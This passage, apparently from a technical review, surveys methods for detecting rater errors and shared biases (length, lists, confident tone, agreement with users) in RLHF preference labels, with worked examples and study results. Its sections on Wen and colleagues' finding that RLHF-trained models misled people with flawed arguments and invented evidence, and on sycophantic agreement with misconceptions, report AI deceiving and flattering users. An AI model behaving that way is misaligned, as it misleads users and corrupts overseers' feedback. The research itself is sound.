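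To measure tastes, the features have to affect the raters' errors as well. Extending the formula for perceived difference, let u_i be how much longer response A is than response B, and let b_j be rater j's liking for length:

P(rater j prefers A on pair i) = σ(Δ_i + b_j × u_i)

If we add 0.5 to every b_j and subtract 0.5 × u_i from every Δ_i, all the probabilities stay the same. We can therefore use the labels to estimate how much more one rater likes length than another, but not how much the group likes it on average, which is the bias that a majority vote leaves in place.

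### When most raters share a bias

Suppose two raters choose the longer response 90% of the time, whatever its quality, and a third chooses the better response 90% of the time. The longer response is better on 60% of pairs. The two length-followers agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with the careful rater on 56.4%. The three-rater formula gives

length-followers: (2a − 1)² = 0.64 × 0.128 / 0.128 = 0.64, so a = 90%

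careful rater: (2a − 1)² = 0.128 × 0.128 / 0.64 = 0.0256, so a = 58%

The true accuracies are the reverse, at 58% for the length-followers and 90% for the careful rater. These labels satisfy every assumption of the Dawid-Skene model if the hidden true answer is which response is longer, not which is better, so collecting more of them would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy would give the one good rater almost no weight, and dismissing the rater with the lowest estimated accuracy would remove that same person.

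A second careful rater would make the problem visible. With four raters and independent errors, the agreement rates must satisfy

(2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₃₄ − 1) = (2c₁₃ − 1)(2c₂₄ − 1)

If raters 1 and 2 choose by length and raters 3 and 4 are careful, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.016. The mismatch shows that the raters form two groups, but not which group judges quality. It would look the same if the groups had different tastes. Gold items or an audit would be needed to tell these possibilities apart.

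The formula can also fail less badly. In the first section's example, where raters were drawn to the wrong response on 15% of pairs, agreement was still 70%, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 81.6% when it is really 72.1%.

### Tests on AI judges

Few published studies have fitted these models to preference labels, and most of those concern AI judges. AI judges are a hard test for the models because they often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), for example, ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

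Gao and colleagues, whose correction of win rates is described in the section on gold items, also tried a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene that needs no human labels. It estimates the win rate and the judges' accuracies together, starting from the mild assumption that the judges do better than chance. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raw win rate | Dawid-Skene, no human labels |
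|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| LLMEval2 (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 19.0 |

The method clearly helped on two datasets and clearly hurt on two others. On the three story and summary datasets, the six judges were only two models with three prompts each, so their errors were probably far from independent. Adding human labels from comparisons of other systems reduced the errors on these three datasets to 8.4, 3.4 and 11.5 points.

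In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining the verdicts of 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models. Their method, also called CARE, is meant to identify influences other than quality that several models share, such as a preference for wordy answers. The table shows the percentage of preference labels that each method matched. The CARE results are from the version designed for discrete answers.

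| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by more than ten points on summaries and lost to it by 15 points on both PKU tasks. We would expect a loss that large if the model had treated a habit shared by the raters as a sign of quality, although the comparison doesn't identify the habit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a smaller loss on a test of logical inference, where Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% and the majority vote 72.0%.

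CARE did better than Dawid-Skene on every row, but it can't identify which shared influence is quality from the labels alone. It either assumes that quality is the strongest one or checks against a small set of human ratings. In the example with two length-followers, the strongest shared influence is length, so the assumption would select length instead of quality.

### BayesJudge and hidden ties

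Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combined human and AI labels in one model. Each pair has a preference strength θ and a tie parameter τ, which determine the chances of three verdicts:

P(A better), P(tie), P(B better) = e^θ / Z, e^τ / Z, e^−θ / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. Unlike Dawid-Skene, the model lets each human rater draw a separate verdict from these chances, so a pair can be a genuine 60–40 split. The rater's 3 × 3 confusion matrix then turns the verdict into a label. Each AI judge has a position bias, which the model estimates by showing the judge both orders.

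The paper proves that forced choices can't reveal how often raters see a tie. Suppose 60% of the recorded choices on a pair favor A. Perhaps 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. If raters who see a tie leave no label, it could also be that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% see a tie. In general, let q be the recorded share for A. For any share of ties u below 1,

P(A better) = (1 − u) × q and P(B better) = (1 − u) × (1 − q)

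produce the same recorded choices, so no amount of data determines u. The paper extends the proof to raters who break ties at random. With fair coin tosses, the same 60% could come from a pair on which 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B and 80% see a tie. A project that wants to know about near-ties therefore has to offer a "tie" option or collect other evidence, such as repeated labels from the same rater.

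In simulations with 1,000 pairs, the method closely recovered the confusion matrices of two simulated human raters. When the researchers added a rater who always chose A, the estimated matrix for that rater showed exactly this behavior, and the estimates for the others barely changed. But the simulated raters had fixed matrices and made independent errors, so the test couldn't show what happens when raters share a bias.

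Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the treatment of position bias could extend to length, but this looks doubtful. Swapping the responses changes which comes first but not which is longer, so the effect of length stays mixed with the effect of quality in both orders.

### Experts and crowdworkers on SummEval

The main real-world test of BayesJudge used 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, with labels from three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers derived the human labels from ratings of individual summaries, not from direct choices between two. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the summary with the higher average counted as preferred. The researchers then hid one person's labels at a time and predicted them from everyone else's.

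| Labels used | Expert labels predicted | Crowdworker labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| Human labels, BayesJudge | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| AI judge only, BayesJudge | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Human labels and AI judge, BayesJudge | 65.3% | 42.3% |

With human labels alone, the five crowdworkers outnumbered the three experts and largely determined which answers the model inferred to be correct. Adding the AI judge moved the inferred answers toward the experts. To confirm this, the researchers made predictions from human labels alone but used the confusion matrices learned with the AI judge. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 67.0% for experts and fell from 68.9% to 43.3% for crowdworkers. The same people's labels can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on which other raters are included.

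This resembles the example with two camps. In the combined model, when A or B was the inferred answer, crowdworkers matched it only 34% to 42% of the time. Someone who ignored the summaries and gave each label at its overall rate would do about as well. But crowdworkers' labels were not random, since the model could predict 69% of them from human labels. They must have been responding to something that the experts and the AI judge weighed differently. This suggests a systematic difference between the groups, though the model can't show whether it is a bias or a taste. The AI judge's agreement with the experts doesn't show which it is either, because the two may share tastes.

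The paper describes the groups differently, noting that crowdworkers matched inferred ties 44% to 54% of the time and attributing this to a habit of "when in doubt, call a tie." But nobody called a tie in this dataset. Ties arose only when a person's average ratings for two summaries were equal. Crowdworkers also produced ties slightly less often than experts did (13.9% against 15.9%). The paper acknowledges that the set of annotators in such datasets varies from item to item, so a matrix for "crowdworker 1" may describe several people.

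The learned matrices contributed little to prediction overall. Assuming instead that every human rater is perfect lowered the typical probability that the model gave to all the labels on an unseen pair by about 7%. In a second test, on 303 MT-Bench comparisons with two human labels each, BayesJudge correctly predicted 71.3% of the held-out labels and GLAD 67.2%, a gap of about five labels out of roughly 120.

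### Estimating user quality from comparison mode

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Each user writes different prompts, so no two users label the same pair, and the methods above have no agreements to work with. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones will choose each model about equally. If μ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users and η_j is the fraction of the time that user j pays attention, then

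P(user j picks the stronger model) = ½ + η_j × (μ − ½)

When μ is 74%, an attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who attends to a fifth of the pairs picks it 55% of the time. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then infers each user's level.

A user's choices alone don't determine both how often the user is attentive and μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be always attentive if μ is 60%, or attentive a fifth of the time and guessing otherwise if μ is 100%. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels. Under that assumption, if all users label the same number of pairs, ranking them by attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose the stronger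 model.

Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 users with 50 comparisons each. They generated the attentive choices with a reward model and the careless ones with coin tosses. They then trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization, which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat its starting version.

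| Stronger model's win rate (μ) | All users | After filtering | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality. When the same model wrote both responses, attentive and careless users looked alike, and filtering did nothing.

These results concern random noise only, because all the simulated attentive users shared one reward model's preferences. Among real users, the filter could also select for bias. If the stronger model writes the longer response to 80% of prompts, a user who always clicks the longer one will pick that model 80% of the time and rank above an attentive user who picks it 74% of the time. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would rank near the bottom, and the filter would discard their labels as careless.

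## Finding mislabeled pairs with a trained model

Annotator models need several labels per pair, but many preference datasets have only one. The predictions of a model trained on the whole dataset can be used in place of the missing labels. The model learns which responses people tend to choose, so its prediction for each pair draws on the labels of similar pairs. Labels that contradict its predictions may be wrong.

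### How confident learning works

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a widely used method of this kind. It applies to any dataset that sorts items into classes, such as safe and unsafe responses, and has five steps:

1. Get out-of-sample probabilities. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and have it predict the labels in the fourth, then rotate. Each item's probabilities then come from a model that never saw its label and so can't have memorized it.
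2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives to the class among items labeled with it, so a class about which the model is overconfident gets a higher bar.
3. Count given labels against likely true labels. An item counts as likely to belong to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, the highest probability decides, and if it reaches none, the item drops out.
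4. Estimate the joint distribution, meaning the share of the dataset with each combination of given and true label. To do this, scale each row of counts to match the number of items with that given label, then divide by the size of the dataset.
5. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative.

Here is an example with ten responses:

| Given label | Probability that the model gives to that label | Threshold |
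|---|---|---|
| Safe (6 responses) | 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 40%, 20% | 70% |
| Unsafe (4 responses) | 95%, 80%, 70%, 15% | 65% |

The last response in the first row has an 80% probability of being unsafe, which is above the 65% threshold, so it counts as likely unsafe. The response before it has a 60% probability of being unsafe, which meets neither threshold, so it is excluded. The last response in the second row has an 85% probability of being safe, so it counts as likely safe.

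| Given label | Likely safe | Likely unsafe | Estimated shares of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 1 | 48% and 12% |
| Unsafe | 1 | 3 | 10% and 30% |

The first row covers only five of the six safe labels, so the method multiplies its counts by 6/5. The estimated error rate is 12% + 10% = 22%. The table also gives a flip rate for each class. 29% (12 / 42) of the truly unsafe responses received a safe label, and 17% (10 / 58) of the truly safe ones received an unsafe label. The response wrongly labeled "unsafe" ranks first among the suspected errors, with a gap of 70 percentage points between the two probabilities.

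The method assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class. A photo of a leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub," but every leopard photo must have the same chance of each error. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if each label is most common in its own class and the model's errors never push a probability across a threshold.

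### One flip rate for shuffled pairs

For preference pairs, the two classes are "left is better" and "right is better." Public datasets often record only which response the rater chose and which the rater rejected, so anyone who applies the method has to assign the sides by coin toss. The toss has nothing to do with the responses. The pairs whose better response lands on the left are therefore a random half of the dataset, with the same average error rate e as the other half:

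P(labeled right | left is better) = P(labeled left | right is better) = e

The joint distribution then has only one unknown, e, and its four cells are (1 − e)/2, e/2, e/2 and (1 − e)/2. As with the confusion matrices in the previous section, this table doesn't distinguish a preference for longer responses from other error. Even a perfect estimate of e would give the amount of error but not its direction.

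The estimate of e can also be too low, because raters make more mistakes on near-ties than on clear-cut pairs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of three kinds of pair, on which raters choose the better response 95%, 82% and 60% of the time, and the model predicts these rates perfectly. The threshold is then 71%. Pairs of the third kind never reach it, so the estimated error rate is the average for the other two kinds, 5% and 18%, which is 11.5%, while the true rate is 21%.

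Confident learning also gave low estimates in a large check of document labels. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers found that 11.8% of 40,000 scanned pages had a wrong or doubtful category. Confident learning put the error rate between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

### When the model learns the bias

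A more serious problem is that a consistent bias looks like correct data. In the first section's example of a large bias, raters were wrong 82% of the time. A model trained on many such labels will give the worse response an 82% probability of being preferred. The labels that contradict this prediction are the correct 18%, and flipping them would make every label on those pairs wrong.

Suspects are labels that the model could not predict from the text. If the bias is smaller than the difference in quality, the model ranks the better response higher and the suspects are real errors. If the bias is larger, the method fails, as a majority vote would. Most suspects will come from random noise or the tastes and quirks of individual raters, so their number is a poor measure of shared bias.

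Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether a reward model could find biased labels planted in its training data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic's HH dataset, flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response, and trained the model on all the pairs. The model gave a flipped label a lower probability than an unaltered one 61.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For labels flipped toward flattering or overly agreeable responses, the figure was 58.5%. The model seems to have scored the same labels it was trained on, so predictions for pairs left out of training might do somewhat better.

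Trusted labels helped much more. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a set of trusted pairs would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would raise the loss are suspect. With trusted pairs in which the better response was short, the detection figure for length bias rose to 80.0%, and 50 such pairs provided most of the benefit. With trusted pairs in which the better response was long, it fell to 20.2%, so the ranking was largely backward. The method could find the bias only because the researchers already knew its direction and chose their trusted pairs accordingly.

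### Estimates for preference and safety data

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) screened 11 sets of safety labels, four of which cover conversations with chatbots. They used an existing language model, rather than training a classifier, to convert each text into a list of numbers, and assumed that texts with similar numbers have the same true label. The labels of three similar texts can then be treated as three raters' labels in the Dawid-Skene model, and their agreement rates determine the flip rates. The researchers flagged the labels that agreed least with those of similar texts.

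| Dataset | Labels detected as wrong | Estimated flip rates, harmless and harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% and 11.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% and 10.7% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 17.4% and 18.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.8% and 50.2% |

Zhu and colleagues note that people had not fully verified the detected errors. The two sets of estimates also differ. For BeaverTails, the flip rates imply that 11% to 15% of the labels are wrong, about twice the share that the method detected. Zhu and colleagues interpret signs of error remaining after cleaning as evidence that their method is conservative.

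The 15.11% for Anthropic Harmless applies to labels on single conversations, not to preference labels. Zhu and colleagues split each pair into two conversations and labeled the preferred one harmless and the other harmful. If both replies were harmful, the preferred conversation got a false "harmless" label even when the rater had chosen correctly. The two conversations usually differed only in the last reply, so the method probably treated many of them as similar texts that should share a label. Flip rates near 50% mean the labels carried no information about harm, which the researchers attribute mainly to the splitting.

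The Red-Team figure has a similar problem. The researchers gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one detected "error," a user asks for help with an unspecified plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help. The rater had judged the full conversation, not that exchange.

Other researchers have used groups of reward models to find errors in preference labels directly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH data, each with the examples in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average, over the ten models, of

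r_chosen − r_rejected

The strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, including the one in which the rater chose "That's a tough one" over advice on studying. To test the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate set of pairs and sorted them by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% where the strength was near zero, and 95.6% in the highest group.

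Preference strength therefore ranks labels well when judged against GPT-4's labels, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases. But a negative strength doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because when the strength is close to zero, the original label is about as likely to match GPT-4's label as not. *RLTHF* (2025) nevertheless flipped every label that received a negative score from a single reward model, including 25% of the HH labels and 20% of those in a summarization dataset.

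Adding more models of this kind doesn't solve shared bias. The ten models learned from the same labels, so they would all learn a consistent bias and agree about it. Existing reward models, like those in the eight-model screen described earlier, may avoid some quirks of a particular dataset, but not biases common to many datasets.

*Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) describes an early search for errors in HH, using a product from Cleanlab, a company that shares its name with the open-source software for confident learning. The product flagged a pair in which the user wanted to know how to make a piñata, but the rater chose a description of piñatas over instructions for making one. Mauck and Mueller call this an accident, but they also report many more pairs in which the rater chose a description that didn't answer the question. A pattern that common could instead have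 a systematic cause. Mauck and Mueller give no error rate.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

A single flip rate treats two long technical answers like two short greetings. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate depend on the pair. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the label, and ε is the pair's flip rate, then

P(observed label) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

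ε = σ(w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ...)

The features h are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their probabilities under the language model, and of their reward scores. Training alternates between the language model, which supplies p, and the weights w.

Suppose that raters' flip rate is 5% on short pairs and 35% on long ones, and that the model gives the labeled response a 20% chance of being the truly preferred one. The probability that the label is a flip is

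ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The probability that the label is wrong is 17% for a short pair and 68% for a long one. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, a method with a constant flip rate would use 20% for both and get 50% in each case. The varying rate can therefore show where errors are concentrated, and a project team can trust the short pair's label and distrust the long pair's.

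The flip rate ε still doesn't show which responses the errors favor. The features don't encode which response is longer, so swapping the responses leaves ε unchanged. Raters who lose concentration on long pairs and raters who always pick the longer response could have the same flip rates.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model, with a separate flip rate for each direction of error. This can represent a length bias. Let η be the share of pairs on which the longer response is better, ε_L the flip rate on those pairs and ε_S the flip rate on the others:

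P(label favors the longer response) = (1 − ε_L) × η + ε_S × (1 − η)

If 70% of labels favor the longer response, that response may be better on 70% of pairs, or it may be better on 50% and raters wrongly choose it on 40% of the rest. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise warns that relying on estimated flip rates in reward modeling can be brittle because those rates are hard to identify accurately.

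Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated errors, and the estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones. But they had generated the errors with the same type of formula that the method uses, reversing every label whose flip probability exceeded 80%. These errors made correct labels wrong on certain pairs, so a model that had learned about quality from the other pairs could detect them. A bias toward longer responses is harder to detect because it favors the longer response in every pair, and the model can learn length as part of quality.

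### What one label can reveal

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the method of Xu and colleagues is guaranteed to recover the true preferences only if its model of the flips is correct. They also prove a limit for any method that has one label per pair. Suppose we know the true score gap d exactly, and half of all labels are flips. The best possible guess about whether a particular label is a flip will be wrong with probability

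1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The chance of a flip is 50% for a tie, 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three points. Finding every flip in a large dataset of n pairs would require the smallest gap to be somewhat above log n, which is about 11.5 points for 100,000 pairs. Real datasets contain many near-ties, so no method can produce a complete list of errors from one label per pair.

Some methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that errors are obvious. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the overall share of wrong labels and ranks the suspect labels without using any trusted ones. It assumes that the correct model would give a flipped label an extremely low probability. This is false for near-ties, where each label has a probability of about 50%. The method also has to learn the correct model, which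 it may not do if most raters share a bias.

### When people check the suspects

In the few studies where people checked the suspects, about half of the labels turned out to be wrong.

| Labels | How the study chose suspects | Suspects judged wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, length (Min and colleagues) | Influence function | 47% | 13% of random pairs |
| HH, flattery (Min and colleagues) | Influence function | 55% | 33% of random pairs |
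| Toxicity of online comments (Zhu and colleagues) | Disagreement with similar texts | 41.5% | 18.9% of unflagged comments |
| Document categories (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*) | Disagreement with the model's prediction | 38% to 53% | 11.8% of all pages |

Only the first two rows concern preference labels. For each bias, Min and colleagues took the 100 most suspicious pairs in the unaltered HH data. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the pairs without seeing the original labels and could call a tie. The error rates of 13% and 33% come from random samples of two different training sets, so the overall error rate within HH is still very uncertain.

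Flipping all 100 length suspects would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct labels wrong; the other 15 pairs were ties. At this level of accuracy, removing suspects is safer than flipping them. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in *Clean First, Align Later* and found that removing pairs flagged by several reward models generally produced better chatbots than flipping their labels.

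The check of online comments also shows how many errors such methods can miss. Zhu and colleagues report that their method detected 415 of the 604 errors that people found, or 68.7%. But half of the comments checked were suspects, which make up only 4.82% of the dataset. When the two groups are weighted by their true sizes, mislabeled suspects make up about 2% of the dataset and other mislabeled comments about 18%, so the method detected only about a tenth of the errors.

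Like the audits described earlier, these checks can't show whether the errors were random or systematic. The search for length bias in HH was for labels that wrongly favored a long response, but a careless click can produce such a label as easily as a preference for long responses can.

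## Predicting label errors from features of the responses

A list of suspected errors doesn't show whether they have a pattern. If raters are biased toward long answers, most of their errors should occur where the worse response is longer. A project with reference answers can test this directly by marking each label right or wrong, then checking whether features such as length, lists, confident tone, flattery or refusal predict the errors.

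### The error regression

For each pair, let u₁ be how much longer the worse response is than the better one, in hundreds of words. Let u₂ be 1 if only the worse response contains a list, −1 if only the better one does, and 0 otherwise. Other features work the same way. A logistic regression then estimates

P(label is wrong) = σ(α + β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + ...)

This is the first section's model of a rater, rewritten to give the probability that the rater prefers the worse response. The quality gap determines α, and each β measures how strongly a feature biases raters toward the response that has more of it.

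Suppose α is −1.5 and β₁ is 0.8. Raters are wrong on 18% of pairs whose responses match in length and all other features. The error rate is 33% when the worse response is 100 words longer and 9% when it is 100 words shorter. Each extra 100 words in the worse response multiplies the odds of an error by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

Even a strong bias may explain few of the errors. The effect of length more than triples the error rate from one of these two kinds of pair to the other, but if the two kinds are equally common, it raises the overall error rate only from 18% to 21%.

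The researchers should check the predictions on pairs they left out of the fitting. With 20 irrelevant features, one on average will look significant at the 5% level by chance, but it won't help predict errors on new pairs. The position of a response can also be a feature, although swapping the responses tests its effect more directly. Traits of the rater can be features too, such as the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues linked to lenient harm ratings.

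### Misleading results and missing features

Errors can be predictable without any bias. Suppose half the pairs have a quality gap of 0.2 points, the other half have a gap of 3 points, and raters make only random slips. They will be wrong on 45% of the first group and 5% of the second. The AUC, a common measure of prediction, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher predicted risk of error than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and predicting from the quality gaps in this example gives 0.77. Evidence of bias has to come from features that show which response the errors favor, such as u₁ and u₂. The total length of a pair may only show where raters find the choice hard.

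Noisy reference answers can also create a false appearance of bias. Suppose the longer response is better on 69% of pairs, raters err on 18.4% of pairs regardless of length, and the reference answers are wrong on a random 10%. Raters will seem to err on 31% of the pairs where the reference favors the shorter response and on 21% of the others. This difference arises because the reference is wrong more often when it favors the shorter response, not because raters have a length bias. Choosing pairs so that the longer and shorter responses are better equally often removes this effect. As with gold items, the regression also misses any bias that the experts share.

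Errors that a regression fails to predict may still be systematic, because the relevant feature may be missing. For example, a regression on response length and list use can't detect that raters trust fake links. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack records of workload, breaks and the material a rater saw earlier. If stress shifts raters' choices, a regression without those records will leave the resulting errors unexplained.

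Relabeling the pairs with new raters, as in the extended audit described earlier, is a partial check, because errors that raters share tend to recur even when no measured feature predicts them.

### Predicting labels instead of errors

Most published analyses have no reference answers and predict the labels themselves:

P(A preferred) = σ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ...)

Each x is response A's value for a feature minus response B's. Such labels can't be used to separate real quality from bias, as the previous section explained for response length.

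The AlpacaFarm figures, 62% for longer responses and 69% for responses with a list, have this ambiguity. Dubois and colleagues told the crowdworkers to consider helpfulness, accuracy, natural language and their own aesthetic taste, so a liking for lists wasn't clearly a mistake. Lists also tend to make a response longer, so the two figures may partly reflect the same preference. The 62% alone is consistent with raters who judge length correctly, overvalue it or undervalue it:

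| Pairs where the longer response is better | Errors on those pairs | Errors on the other pairs | Longer response chosen | Raters' view of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 18% | 18% | 62% | No bias |
| 50% | 8% | 32% | 62% | Overvalue it |
| 80% | 25% | 10% | 62% | Undervalue it |

Expert labels on a sample of the pairs would supply the first three columns. A preference for length is an error only to the extent that raters choose longer responses that the experts consider worse.

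Researchers can also build matched pairs by taking a response and writing a second version that makes the same points in more words, then asking raters to choose between them. The longer version contains no extra information, so a consistent preference for it is a bias, unless the project counts a fuller style as a merit. A second set of pairs, in which the extra words add useful detail, would show whether raters can tell useful detail from padding. However, artificial padding may be easier to notice than the padding in ordinary responses.

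### Confident tone and persuasive wrong answers

The assertiveness experiment by Hosking and colleagues comes close to an error regression. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

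But the crowdworkers judged responses one at a time, not in pairs, and the researchers who designed the experiment also supplied the reference answers. A separate group of crowdworkers gave overall quality scores. Refusals lowered these scores most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters may therefore prefer a confident falsehood both because they miss the error and because they give accuracy little weight.

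In a later study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), many people approved wrong answers. Participants were given a long passage, a question, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers compared arguments from a model before and after RLHF, on questions that both versions got wrong.

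| Reward model used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |

People who guessed would approve at most half of the wrong answers. Random errors can therefore explain the approval rates before training but not after it, when the arguments were leading participants toward the wrong answer. In a similar test with computer programs, approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

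The features behind these errors would be hard to include in a regression, and counting words or lists would not reveal them. In their feedback, participants described arguments with subtle logical flaws and evidence that was invented or selectively chosen. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the participants wrote for them. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

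### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) predicts labels in one analysis and tests for errors in another. In the first, GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic's HH dataset on 23 features, coding each as −1, 0 or +1. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

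This result doesn't show that raters made errors, because the feature covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs, and a response that respects a preference is often better. The regression still suggests how large a test for errors would need to be. Raising the chance that raters choose a response from 50% to 56% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. If raters are otherwise wrong 18% of the time, detecting an effect of that size takes about 900 pairs that have reference answers and differ in the feature.

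For the second analysis, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a response that agreed with each one with a response that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. This could be bias or noise, because raters who can't tell which response is right may guess, which would also move choices toward 50%. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to select each from 4,096 attempts. The raters didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could recognize a falsehood, not whether they liked being flattered.

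How often the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a response that agreed with a misconception depended on the alternative. It preferred the agreeing response to a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing response. Much of its apparent preference for agreement may therefore have been a preference for detail. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it preferred agreement to an explained correction 45% of the time.

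A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examines when raters prefer agreement. It used an AI grader to classify users' claims and rate how strongly each response agreed with them. The table shows how often raters chose the response that agreed more, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a dataset from annotators in five countries.

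| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is the main exception and the best sign of bias in the table. If users had rewarded only sound judgment, that figure should have been negative. But the agreeable response may have been better in other ways, since the two responses usually came from different models. Some groups in the table also have just over 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points.

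Researchers can't infer such a bias from a chatbot's flattery alone. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery and undue agreement in three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward.

### Choices compared with the same raters' scores

Quality ratings can partly replace reference answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and also scored both. The chosen answer had a lower accuracy score than the rejected one in 2.1% of comparisons and a lower harmlessness score in 4.0%. The paper instead emphasizes that the chosen answer was no better on accuracy in 39.0% of comparisons and no better on harmlessness in 46.0%. Most of those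 cases were ties, and choosing the clearer of two equally accurate answers is not an error.

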